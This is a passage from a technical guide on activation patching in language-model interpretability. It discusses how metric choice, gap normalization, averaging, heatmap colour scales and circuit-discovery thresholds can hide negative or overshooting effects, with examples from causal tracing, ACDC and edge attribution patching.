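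Measuring effects by probability can also change where the positive ones seem to be. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and added up the effects at each token of the subject. With swapped subjects, the total at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. They recommend against probability in general, mainly because it can miss negative components.

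### Dividing by the gap

Dividing every score in a figure by the same number changes only the units, but dividing each prompt's effect by that prompt's gap also changes each prompt's weight in the average.

In an invented example with two prompts, a patch raises the probability of the right answer by 0.20 on the first prompt, where the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 0.40. On the second, it raises the probability by 0.03, and the gap is only 0.01. Dividing each rise by its gap gives ratios of 0.5 and 3. The second row of the table below is the same except that the patch lowers the probability on the second prompt.

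| Effects on the two prompts | Mean of the ratios | Mean after capping ratios at ±1 | Mean effect / mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 of 0.40, and 0.03 of 0.01 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 of 0.40, and −0.03 of 0.01 | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.41 |

In the first row, the same data give either a large overshoot or slightly more than half recovery, depending on the method. In the second, the sign also depends on the method, so a researcher could do the arithmetic correctly and report either that the component opposes the answer or that it supports it.

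The ratio of means, in the last column, also averages the two ratios, but weights each by the size of its gap. The first prompt gets 98% of the weight and the second gets 2%, whereas the ordinary mean of ratios weights them equally. Equal weights are reasonable if each prompt is an equally good example of the behaviour, but the corruption had little effect on a prompt with a tiny gap, so a small irrelevant change in the output can produce a huge ratio.

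A gap can also be negative, if the corruption makes the answer more likely. The ratio is then negative when the patch makes the answer more likely, and a reader could take the minus sign to mean the opposite.

#### Small denominators in practice

Zhang and Nanda found an extreme case while repeating work on arithmetic in GPT-J by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023). The metric devised for that work averages the relative changes in the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. The first term divides the rise in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. Swapping the numbers in the problem usually makes that divisor tiny, so this term dominates the result and exaggerates the differences between layers. Neither term can fall below −1, but a patch that raises the right answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 gives the first term a value of 499. In an average over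 prompts, a few helpful ones could easily outweigh many harmful ones.

One way to avoid small denominators is to leave out the prompts that produce them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* keeps only prompt pairs whose gap is above 0.5, which also excludes negative gaps, and whose clean score is positive. The filter limits the inflation but doesn't remove it, because a change of 0.6 on a pair with a gap just above 0.5 still scores almost 1.2.

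Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, patched ordinary language models and masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. For each fact, they divided the recovered probability by the gap, then averaged over facts. When they compared the two kinds of model on facts with similar clean probabilities, they left out facts with a clean probability below 0.1 because the ratio became unstable there.

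The masked diffusion models had weaker peaks at every level of confidence above that cut-off. Some averages were still erratic. For LLaMA-3-8B, the peak was 71% for facts with a clean probability between 0.1 and 0.2, 45% between 0.2 and 0.3, and 71% between 0.3 and 0.4. Park and Jo attribute the dip to the middle group having only 32 facts.

Other researchers use raw units when the gap is small. *reward-lens* can divide a patch's effect by the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. In ArmoRM, one of its two test models, that difference averages 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the type of prompt, and the paper reports effects in each model's own units. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) generally reports percentages of the gap, but uses absolute units in an appendix to avoid unstable ratios.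 It also averages the corrupted run over five draws of noise for each prompt, which makes the baseline less erratic.

Raw units have a drawback too, since they can hide above-full effects. In Skywork, the other *reward-lens* model, patching the first MLP layer on one pair of responses changed the reward by 30.31. This number means little without the average difference in reward for that type of prompt, which is 6.4. The patch apparently had several times the effect of changing the whole response, which a normalized score would have made obvious.

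### Saynova and colleagues' cap

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) had a good reason to normalize each prompt separately. They suspected that earlier averages over factual prompts mixed several processes. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may know the fact or may only recognize a Swedish-sounding name.

One study sorted prompts by whether the model recalled a fact, used a heuristic such as the sound of a name, or guessed, with a fourth group for ordinary text that does not call for a fact. It added Gaussian noise to the subject of each prompt, restored clean activations at different layers and positions, and measured the probability of the model's original prediction. Without normalization, prompts with confident predictions would dominate the average, because only their probabilities can fall and recover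 by a large amount.

They defined the normalized effect on each prompt as

**(patched − noised) / |clean − noised|**

Saynova and colleagues found some values outside the range from −1 to 1, mostly on low-probability predictions. They called these values "unnatural" and capped them at −1 and 1. They reasoned that restoring an activation should not bring back more probability than the clean run had, and that capping puts every prompt on the same scale.

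#### Testing the reason

A patch can restore support for an answer without restoring the opposition to it, which can push the measured effect above 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz's 120% result in Pythia-410m shows that such an excess can be too consistent to be chance.

The reasoning also does not justify the cap at −1, because effects below −1 do not come from restoring too much. If the noise lowers the probability, an effect below −1 is possible only when the noised probability is more than half the clean one, since a probability cannot be negative. The lower cap therefore applies only to prompts on which the noise did relatively little.

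The upper cap can affect many more prompts. If the clean probability is 0.05 and the noised one is 0.01, the normalized effect can range from −0.25 to 24.75. A cap at 1 removes nearly all of that range but leaves negative values unchanged. It makes the average less sensitive to tiny gaps between the clean and noised probabilities, but it also gives a real overshoot the same value as one produced only by dividing by a tiny gap.

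With an absolute value in the denominator, a positive score always means that the patch made the predicted word more likely. But when noise raises that word's probability, full recovery scores −1 instead of 1. For example, if the clean probability is 0.10 and the noised probability is 0.14, a patch that restores the clean value exactly lowers the probability by 0.04 and scores −1.

Such prompts exist, though they may be rare. Saynova and colleagues checked 1,209 facts from CounterFact, a widely used dataset, and found 22 on which noise made GPT-2 XL's prediction more likely. Some of these prompts reveal the answer even without the subject, such as "is affiliated with the religion of", which always led to "Islam". The main patching results use a different dataset, where the share could be higher or lower.

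The second reason, putting prompts on the same scale, is stronger. Dividing the mean effect by the mean gap would avoid extreme ratios, but it would also give most of the weight back to the confident predictions. The cap keeps the weights more equal, but it hides how often and how far the effects exceeded 1.

#### What normalizing changed

Previous studies found a strong effect in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token and took this as a sign that those layers store facts. Saynova and colleagues found the same peak when they combined exact-recall, heuristic and guesswork prompts in roughly equal numbers without normalizing, but the exact-recall prompts dominated that result. After normalization, the peak was weaker but still present.

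They concluded that averages over mixed prompts do not represent each kind of prompt, and that comparing normalized with raw results can reveal that the prompts are mixed. When they analysed each kind separately, only exact recall had a clear peak at the last subject token. This result is good evidence for their main claim, and it does not depend on how they combined the kinds.

The weaker peak in the combined results is harder to interpret because division and capping were introduced together. Equal weights and cutting off values above 1 could each lower a peak, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The main figures also use the predictions with the highest probabilities. For the predictions with the lowest probabilities, the last token of the prompt had larger effects, so the pattern differs most among the prompts where small gaps and the cap matter most.

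### Effects that cancel in an average

Suppose a component has an effect of +0.4 on half the prompts in a dataset and −0.4 on the other half. Its average effect is 0, the same as for a component that has no effect on any prompt. No choice of metric or denominator can recover the difference once the researcher has averaged the scores.

The same mechanism can have positive and negative effects. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small works against the answer when the answer repeats an earlier token and helps it when a repeat would be wrong. In a dataset with both kinds of prompt, the head's average effect would depend mostly on how many of each the researcher included.

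#### Cancellation across positions

Effects can also cancel within one prompt. Many automatic methods for finding circuits score each connection between components by adding its effects at every token position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this matters on IOI in GPT-2 small, using a fast approximation to patching.

They ranked the connections in two ways. One ranking took the absolute value of the effect at each position and then added across positions. The other added the signed effects across positions and then took the absolute value of each prompt's total, so positive and negative effects at different positions could cancel. The two rankings differed in 17.1% of the top 1% of connections and 12.1% of the top 10%. Rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data differed in only 3.9% and 2.3%,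 respectively.

These results exclude cancellation between prompts, because both rankings took absolute values before combining prompts. Haklay and colleagues note that Kramár and colleagues had already reported cancellation between prompts in 2024. Haklay and colleagues' method scores each part of the sentence separately, which removes much of the cancellation between positions. It still averages signed scores over prompts, so a connection that helps on half of them and harms on the rest can get an average score near zero.

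#### The cost of absolute values

Averaging absolute effects prevents cancellation, so the component with effects of +0.4 and −0.4 scores 0.4 and stands out from E. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how language models recover from misspelled or replaced words, reports the mean absolute change in a logit when clean activations replace corrupted ones. Park and Jo do the same for an approximate measure of each MLP layer's contribution, and say this is to avoid cancellation. Neither average shows whether the components raised or lowered the answer.

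An absolute average can also give a high score to a component with inconsistent effects. If a component's effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, its mean absolute effect is about 0.4, the same as that of a component that adds 0.4 on every prompt.

Summing absolute values over positions has a similar problem, because many small effects can outweigh one large one. Haklay and colleagues ranked connections by the sum of their absolute effects and by their largest effect at any position. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.5% between the two rankings, compared with 3.6% in the control comparison.

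#### When cancellation is useful

Some cancellation removes an unwanted effect. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) patches in both directions between versions of a model that are asked whether they have become "safer" or "riskier", then averages the normalized effects. Suppose that replacing an activation moves the answer towards "riskier" by 0.4 of the gap, whatever the replacement contains. This counts as +0.4 in one direction and −0.4 in the other, and the average of 0 correctly shows that the patch transferred no information about the answer.

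If a patch has opposite effects in the two directions, they can cancel in the average. Readers then cannot tell from the average alone whether the patch had an effect in either direction. Reporting the two directions separately would show these effects.

#### Averages over trained models

The same problem arises when researchers average over several trained copies of a model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patched the last layers of four copies of Mamba-130M, a language model without attention, each fine-tuned with a different random seed. On one task the patch recovered an average of 97.5% of the gap in the correct label's logit, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points between seeds.

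Four invented results of 100%, 100%, 99% and 91% would give this summary, and so would 102%, 100.5%, 94.5% and 93%. Two seeds exceed 100% in the second set and none do in the first. With only four values, printing all of them would take little more space than the mean and standard deviation.

### How recent papers measure and average

These papers from 2025 and 2026 do not share a standard procedure:

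| Paper | What it measures | Divided by | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poonia and Jain | Correct option's logit relative to the mean of four | Nothing | Questions where one persona is right and the other wrong |
| *Failure by Interference* | Correct token's logit as a share of the largest | Gap between the full model and the corrupted run | Test prompts |
| Kulumba and colleagues | French minus English logits | Gap between clean and corrupted runs | 100 prompts, with five draws of noise each |
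| *reward-lens* | Reward | Nothing in the main experiments | Nothing: one pair of responses per category |
| Park and Jo | Probability of the correct answer | Each fact's own gap | Facts the model gets right |
| *Refit the Probe* | Correct label's logit | Gap between clean and corrupted runs | 200 pairs for each of four seeds |
| *Introspecting Alignment Shifts* | Log probability of "safer" minus "riskier" | Each pair's own gap | 500 pairs of templates in both directions |
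| *Spontaneous Context Restoration* | Absolute change in a logit | Nothing | Token positions within each group |

The same score can therefore mean different things in different papers. A score of 0.5 is half the lost probability in Park and Jo's formula, averaged with equal weight for each fact, but half the lost difference in logits between two languages in Kulumba and colleagues' formula. Converting between the two scores requires the original logits.

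Overshoot also means something different when a model predicts a number instead of choosing between answers. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies the usual formula to a model that makes such predictions from a table of data. There, a score above 1 means that the patched prediction went past the clean one, which may bring it closer to the true value or take it further away.

### What to choose

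Logit difference is the best main metric when the task has a clear right and wrong answer, because it can show both opposition and overshoot. Researchers should also report the correct answer's log probability, to catch patches that only suppress the wrong answer. Logit difference ignores all tokens except the two answers, and it depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. KL divergence is a reasonable substitute for open-ended behaviour with no obvious pair of answers, but it cannot show overshoot, and in ablations it doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative.

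Calculating several metrics takes little compute compared with running the model. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend storing the results in one table with a row for each patch and a column for each metric. Researchers who need to use probability, for example to compare with older work, should report the average clean and corrupted probabilities so that readers can work out the lowest and highest possible scores.

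The safest way to normalize is usually to divide the mean effect by the mean gap and state that gap in raw units. This gives prompts with large gaps the most influence, so it is a poor choice for a question like Saynova and colleagues', where each prompt should count equally. In that case, researchers can divide each prompt's effect by its own gap, if they set a minimum gap before seeing the results and report how many prompts it excludes. Their conclusions then apply only to prompts on which the corruption has a clear effect.

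The median of the ratios handles extreme values better than a cap does, since a few huge ratios barely change it. But it can miss a component that has an unusual effect on a minority of prompts. Anyone who caps the ratios should report how many values fell beyond each limit.

When averaging effects, researchers should keep the sign and report the spread across prompts and the share of prompts with a negative effect. They should also average separately over groups that might respond differently, such as the two orders of the names, the two directions of patching or the different kinds of factual prompt. Smaller groups give wider confidence intervals. Comparing many groups will also turn up some differences by chance, so it is best to choose the groups in advance or confirm surprising differences on new prompts.

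## Drawing signed effects in colour

Even if a researcher has kept the sign of every effect, a heatmap can hide it. The cause is often a default setting in the plotting software, so the researcher may not notice.

### How software chooses a colour

To colour a heatmap, plotting software needs a lower limit, an upper limit and a palette (an ordered range of colours). It first works out where each value lies between the limits:

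**position = (value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)**

It then takes the colour at that position, where 0 is one end of the palette and 1 is the other. With limits of 0 and 2, for example, a value of 0.5 gets the colour a quarter of the way along.

A value beyond the limits has a position below 0 or above 1, where the palette has no colour. Many programs use the nearest end colour instead, which is a form of clipping. The Plotly plotting library's manual page *Continuous Color Scales and Color Bars in Python* describes a palette from blue to red with limits of 100 and 200. Every value of 100 or less is blue and every value of 200 or more is red, so 100 and −5,000 look the same.

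The alternative is to give values outside the colour range their own colours. Covert Lab, a research group that simulates bacterial cells, describes both options in the documentation for its plotting code. With clipping on, the code moves each outside value to the nearest limit, which the lab warns can "lead to misinterpretation of the data". With clipping off, the value stays outside the range, and the palette can give it a special colour.

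If the researcher sets no colour limits, the software usually uses the smallest and largest values in the data, so the same effect can have different colours in two figures. According to ProPlot's *2D plotting commands*, that library by default calculates the limits only from data inside the visible part of the axes. Cropping a heatmap to the later layers could therefore recolour the remaining cells.

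### Five components, four heatmaps

The table below shows how the invented five-component network would look under four settings. The percentages give the colour strength, from 0% (palest) to 100% (darkest). The last column assumes the heatmap also contains a sixth component, F, with an effect of 3.00.

| Component | Effect | One hue, limits 0 and 1 | One hue, automatic limits | Two hues, limits ±0.70 | Two hues, limits ±3.00 |
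|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 70% | 100% | Red, 100% | Red, 23% |
| B | 0.40 | 40% | 70% | Red, 57% | Red, 13% |
| C | 0.20 | 20% | 50% | Red, 29% | Red, 7% |
| D | −0.30 | 0% | 0% | Blue, 43% | Blue, 10% |
| E | 0.00 | 0% | 30% | Neutral | Neutral |

If the colour scale uses one hue and runs from 0 to 1, D and E have the same pale colour. A reader would see three components that help and two that do nothing. This scale also hides overshoot, because the joint patch of A, B and C, at 1.30, would look the same as exact recovery.

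Automatic limits, which run from −0.30 to 0.70, do give D and E different shades, but the shades are misleading. D is the palest square, so it seems to have the least effect, although its effect is larger in magnitude than C's. E has no effect but is visibly tinted. A reader can still interpret the squares correctly by working out from the colour bar which shade means zero, but nothing in the heatmap marks that shade.

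A two-hue colour scale centred on zero solves both problems. D is clearly blue, E is neutral, and the strength of the colour shows that D's effect is larger in magnitude than C's and smaller than B's.

The software has to stretch the limits to ±3.00 to fit F, so D fades from 43% blue to 10%. The sign is still correct, but a reader could easily miss it on a page with 144 small squares. An outlier like F can come from a few prompts with tiny gaps between the clean and corrupted runs, in which case one badly measured cell makes all the well-measured ones fainter.

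A two-hue palette needs its neutral colour at zero, which automatic limits don't guarantee. With limits of −0.30 and 0.70, the neutral colour falls halfway between them, at 0.20. C then looks inert, and E is 40% blue, the colour of a component that opposes the answer. The library contact-map, which analyses molecular simulations, has data that cannot be negative, so by default it uses only the upper half of a two-hue palette to keep the neutral colour at zero.

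### The causal tracing heatmaps

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used single-hue heatmaps to argue that GPT models store facts in particular layers. Their method, causal tracing, is denoising with Gaussian noise as the corruption. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the subject, "The Space Needle", restored GPT-2 XL's clean state at one layer and one token, and recorded the probability of "Seattle".

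Meng and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 facts the model knew, with ten noise samples for each. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report the gap as 18.6 percentage points.

The heatmaps show layers along one axis and tokens along the other, in purple for whole states, green for MLP outputs and red for attention outputs. Restoring whole states has a strong effect at the last token of the prompt in the late layers, which is unsurprising because the model gives its answer there. It also has a strong effect at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points, or 0.47 of the gap. Restoring MLP outputs at that token raised it by at most 6.6 points (0.35 of the gap), and restoring attention outputs by only 1.6 points (0.09).

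From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers store facts. At the subject's last token, these layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has memorized about it. Attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt.

The researchers had other evidence besides the heatmaps. In one experiment, they restored a state while freezing that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs, so the lowest-layer states seem to act through the MLP layers above them. The researchers also used a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to change facts by editing the weights of a single MLP layer. After an edit to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer to the old one on 96.4% of rephrased prompts.

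#### What one hue leaves out

These figures use hue to show the type of component, so only darkness can show the effect. The captions do not give the value of the palest shade. If it is the corrupted score, any negative effects have the same shade as effects of zero, as D does with E. If it is the lowest value in the data, the palest cell has the most negative effect, and an effect of zero has some darker shade.

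The average corrupted probability is 8.47%, so a patch could in principle lower it by up to 8.47 points, almost as much as the 8.7-point rise at the main peak. A scale that begins at the corrupted score has no colour for these decreases. Meng and colleagues released their code as *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, with a notebook that traces any statement, so readers can redraw the heatmaps with their own colour limits.

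The appendix redraws the GPT-2 XL averages as line plots with 95% confidence intervals. In a line plot, negative effects appear below zero on the axis, whatever colours the researcher has chosen. The appendix also gives similar plots for other models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. According to the caption, restoring a state in GPT-NeoX at a token before the subject's last one had a negative effect, not just a weak one.

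The text of the appendix does not discuss this. It describes GPT-NeoX's traces as similar to those of GPT-2 XL, with the same peak at the last subject token. It does mention another difference, that early attention layers matter more in the larger model, so the researchers did not leave out every mismatch. But a reader who looked only at the peaks would not learn that restoring part of the subject's name can make the right answer less likely.

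The appendix also shows traces for single facts that depart from the usual pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric", restoring "Electric" does little to recover the location of the company's headquarters, while restoring "Mitsubishi" has a strong effect. The trace for "Madame de Montesson" is similar, with "Madame" as the important word. In one of these traces, the effect at the last subject token is negative.

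#### A replication with automatic limits

*Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023) reproduces the Space Needle example as a tutorial for pyvene, a library for experiments that change a model's activations. It uses the same purple, green and red palettes and plots the probability of "Seattle" directly. That probability was 0.976 in the clean run and 0.026 in the corrupted run, so an effect of zero appears in the shade for 0.026.

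The code sets no colour limits, so they depend on the data. This avoids clipping but barely helps to show negative effects. Restoring the final layer's state at the last word brings back the full clean probability, so the purple scale must reach 0.976. A negative effect can only lie between 0 and 0.026, which is less than 3% of that scale. A patch that reduced the probability of "Seattle" to zero would therefore look almost the same as one that did nothing.

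A two-hue palette would not fix this figure, because the metric has already squeezed the negative effects into a narrow range. Log probability would widen that range, so that cutting the probability from 0.026 to 0.0026 would count as large an effect as raising it to 0.26. The researcher therefore needs to choose a suitable metric before choosing the colours.

Automatic limits also differ between the three panels because the tutorial draws each one separately. A dark green cell and a dark red cell can represent quite different probabilities, so readers have to read the values from each colour bar to compare MLP layers with attention layers.

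### Cells that cover ten layers

The colours in the green and red heatmaps show the effect of restoring ten consecutive layers together. Meng and colleagues grouped the layers because restoring the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time generally had negligible effects. They plotted each result at the middle of its group, so the colour at layer 17 represents the joint effect of layers 13 to 22.

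Neighbouring cells in such a heatmap share nine of their ten layers, so a smooth dark band is partly a product of the method. Even a single influential layer would produce a band ten cells wide. The band's exact position also depends on where each group of layers starts. The pyvene tutorial's groups start five layers before the plotted layer instead of four, which moves everything one cell towards the later layers.

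A window can also hide a negative layer. Suppose nine of the ten layers each have an effect of +0.05 and the tenth has −0.30. If the effects add, the window scores +0.15. The cell is positive even though the largest effect in it is negative. No palette can show this, because the researcher combined the layers before drawing the figure.

In practice, the effect of patching a window of layers together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers one at a time at the last subject token, summed the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared these sums with the effects of patching the same layers together. Like Meng and colleagues, they corrupted the input with noise and measured effects in probability. The joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers gave only a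 weak peak, around layer 15.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the larger peak from window patching. Layers in a window may together produce an effect that none of them can produce alone, such as strongly raising the logit of the right answer. Patching the whole window also stops corrupted information from passing through those layers, whereas after a single-layer patch the next layer can add corrupted information again. The first reason would make the larger peak a real property of the model, while the second has more to do with the experiment. They recommend patching single layers first, and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

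Patching a window of layers together can be reasonable when many layers each contribute a little. But the colour then shows the effect of the whole group, so the axis label should give the window's width. The single-layer results should appear beside it, because only they can show whether a layer inside the window has a negative effect.

### Do the negative effects contradict the storage claim?

The negative effects in GPT-NeoX rule out the reading that pale cells in the heatmaps have no influence on recall. They do not directly contradict Meng and colleagues' claim about where facts are stored, because that claim concerns MLP layers at the subject's last token, while the caption describes whole states at earlier tokens. A model could store facts exactly where they propose and still become less likely to give the right answer when an experimenter restores the state at an earlier token.

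There are several possible causes. Restoring one word of a name while the rest stays noisy might suggest a different subject, as a clean "Space" followed by a noisy "Needle" could point to Houston. Noise might also disrupt the components that read the restored state, as it seems to do with head 0.10 in GPT-2 small. Or the restored state might activate components that suppress the answer.

Since a probability cannot fall below 0, a clearly negative average effect must come mostly from prompts where the right answer stays fairly likely despite the noise. In some of these, the wording may be enough to predict the answer without the subject, as in the prompts ending in "is affiliated with the religion of" that Saynova and colleagues found. A researcher could test these explanations by repeating the trace with swapped subjects, measuring the logit difference, and separating prompts by their corrupted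 probability.

The negative effect at the last subject token of a single fact is more relevant to the claim, but Meng and colleagues presented it as an exception. It fits a modified version of the claim, in which the model recalls a fact at whichever word identifies the subject, often but not always the last one.

#### Stronger objections

Other findings count more strongly against the claim. Across window sizes, Zhang and Nanda found that the MLP peak was two to five times as high when they corrupted prompts with noise as when they swapped the subject for another. They do not call the noise results illusory, and swapping gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. But the size of the peak clearly depends on how the prompt is corrupted.

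Where the MLP effect appears strongest depends on the metric, with noise as well as with swapped subjects. In Zhang and Nanda's noise experiment, the total MLP effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times the total at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, the original metric, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference, the metric they recommend.

The success of weight editing is also weaker support than it first appears. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts which edits will work. The layer they edited predicted success far better than the tracing results did. Tracing was related to success in only one of the variants of the editing problem they tried. Edits and traces can still both favour the middle layers on average, as Meng and colleagues found, but a strong trace at a layer is a poor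 predictor of whether editing that layer will change the fact.

In 2025 it was still an open question how much a successful edit can show about where a behaviour is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch examine this by looking for the best possible edit at a given location, which allows locations to be compared fairly. An edit is good evidence for one location only if equally well-chosen edits elsewhere do worse.

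Researchers still use the method. Park and Jo, for example, looked for similar peaks in masked diffusion models in 2026 and found weaker ones. The evidence supports the claim that in several GPT models, groups of middle MLP layers at the subject's last token contribute to recalling many facts. This is narrower than the original claim, and it does not establish that those layers store the facts or that the subject's other tokens are unimportant.

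### Settings that keep the sign visible

A heatmap of signed effects should use two hues, with the neutral colour at zero and the colour limits equally far from zero on either side. *Latent Feature Attribution*, an example from the interpretability library LXT, finds the largest absolute value in the data and uses plus and minus that value as the limits of a blue-white-red palette, so white always marks zero.

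Under LXT's rule, one outlier can wash out the rest, as F does in the invented network. For normalized effects, it is often better to fix the limits at −1 and 1, since 1 means full recovery. If all the effects are small, as they often are for single heads, narrower limits show them more clearly. A researcher could set the limit at the 98th percentile of the absolute effects, which leaves about three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads outside it.

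Those three heads have the strongest effects in the figure, so they need to stand out. The researcher can turn clipping off and choose one colour for values above the upper limit and another for values below the lower limit, both distinct from the colours in the main scale. Some libraries use the end colours for these values unless the user changes them, so the result is worth checking. Writing the value inside each of these cells is even clearer.

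Panels that readers will compare should have the same colour limits. Untested cells need a pattern or a colour from outside the palette, because leaving them white makes them look like cells with no effect. Red and blue of equal darkness become the same grey in a black-and-white print, so it helps to put a minus sign in each strongly negative cell.

Outlining the cells whose confidence intervals exclude zero separates them from the uncertain ones and lets colour show only the size and sign of the effect. Fading the uncertain cells also keeps the pattern visible, but on a white background a faded strong effect looks like a reliable weak one. Blanking them out would hide weak negative effects along with the noise.

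The caption should give the metric, the colour limits, and the lowest and highest values, even if they fall outside the limits. With limits of −1 and 1, a figure of the invented network including F would show A as 70% red, D as 30% blue, E as neutral, and F in a separate colour such as black. The caption could read: "Normalized logit difference, single components. Colours run from −1 to 1; black marks values above 1. Lowest value −0.30 (D), highest 3.00 (F)."

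## Rankings, thresholds and diagrams that drop the sign

Researchers often publish patching results as a short list of important components, or as a network diagram with boxes for components and arrows for the edges between them. Both formats leave out most of the measurements, and whether any opposing components remain depends on the selection rule.

### Three ways to shorten a list

The table below applies three common rules to the invented five-component network. A, B and C support the answer with effects of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20, D opposes it with an effect of −0.30, and E has no effect. In the last row, thirty components with effects of −0.01 each replace D.

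| Rule | Components kept | Their joint effect | What happens to the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest absolute effects | A, B, D | 0.80 | D stays, but appears as 0.30 |
| Three largest signed effects | A, B, C | 1.30 | D disappears |
| All absolute effects above 0.05 | A, B, C | 1.30 | All thirty disappear |

Ranking by absolute value puts D ahead of C, which makes sense if the goal is to find the components that matter most. But if the list also prints absolute values, D's negative effect looks positive. The three printed numbers add up to 1.40, although the components' joint effect is only 0.80.

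Ranking by signed value puts D last, below a component that has no effect. This is fine for a list of supporting components, as long as the list is titled that way.

The threshold removes all thirty small components. Each has little effect alone, but together they oppose the answer as strongly as D did. A lower threshold would keep them, but in a real model it would also keep many components whose measured effects are only noise. Another common rule keeps the largest components until they cover 80% of the total absolute effect. It also drops all thirty, because A, B and C already make up 1.30 of 1.60, or 81%.

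### A precedent in image classification

Researchers who explain image classifiers made similar choices years earlier. In 2017, Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap over a picture to show which regions support a class such as "cat" and sets all negative values to zero. They reasoned that negative regions probably belong to other objects, and found that keeping the negative values made the maps less accurate at locating the chosen object. They also offered a separate map of the regions that count against the class.

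Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in the same year. It makes pixel-level maps less noisy by averaging the maps for many slightly altered copies of a picture. They took absolute values for colour photographs. A pixel's sign shows whether brightening it would raise the class's score, so a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one get opposite signs, though both are evidence of a ball. Smilkov and colleagues kept the sign for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also capped the most extreme values, because a few very bright pixels could leave the rest of the map almost black.

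Both choices made the pictures clearer, but SmoothGrad's reason for taking absolute values does not apply to patching. A negative effect on the logit difference means the same thing for every component, so removing the sign loses information readers could use.

### Automatic circuit discovery

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC that finds circuits by removing edges from the full model. It works back from the output, treating each edge in the same way:

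1. It replaces the activation that the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
2. It measures how much worse the remaining network does on a chosen metric.
3. If the loss is below a threshold, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.

If the metric is the logit difference, removing an opposing edge raises the score. The drop in score is then negative, which is below any positive threshold, so ACDC removes the edge. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small with this metric, it missed the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 at every threshold. Some small circuits found by optimizing the logit difference had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

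KL divergence counts any departure from the full model's predictions as a loss, so an opposing edge can survive pruning, but in practice this required a very low threshold. At 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but missed both negative heads. At about 0.004, it kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including edges between the negative heads, but it also kept many heads that Wang and colleagues had not found.

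In the invented network, ACDC's result depends heavily on the threshold. If "Mary" and "John" share all the probability, removing D from the intact network raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.023, and removing C raises it to 0.019. ACDC keeps both components at a threshold of 0.01 and drops both at 0.05. At 0.02, the result depends on which component it tests first. If it starts with D, it keeps D and then removes C. If it starts with C, it removes C. Removing D then brings the predictions closer to the full model's, so ACDC removes D too, leaving only A and B. That circuit's logit difference is 3.4, close to the full model's 3.

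As a remedy, Conmy and colleagues tried keeping every edge whose removal changes the logit difference by more than a threshold in either direction. This recovered the published IOI circuit even less well than the ordinary logit difference did. They also tried keeping the edges needed to match the full model's logit difference, but this was unstable, with values ranging from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run.

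"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability", which introduced ACDC, concludes that KL divergence was the least flawed metric tried. ACDC recovered the IOI circuit's edges with a score of 0.87 using KL divergence and 0.59 using logit difference, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper still lists missed negative components as a limitation of ACDC and calls for algorithms that could find them at higher thresholds.

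### Scoring edges with gradients

ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this with edge attribution patching (EAP). For each edge, EAP multiplies the difference between the corrupted and clean activations by the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with the activation. EAP can score every edge with two runs of the model and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients.

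On IOI, these scores are mostly negative for edges from the Name Movers, because corrupting those edges lowers the logit difference. They are mostly positive for edges from the negative heads, so a positive score in this convention means that the edge opposes the correct answer. Syed and colleagues defined an edge's importance as the size of the change it causes, so they took absolute values and kept the highest-scoring edges. The resulting circuit can include opposing edges, but its scores no longer show which ones they are.

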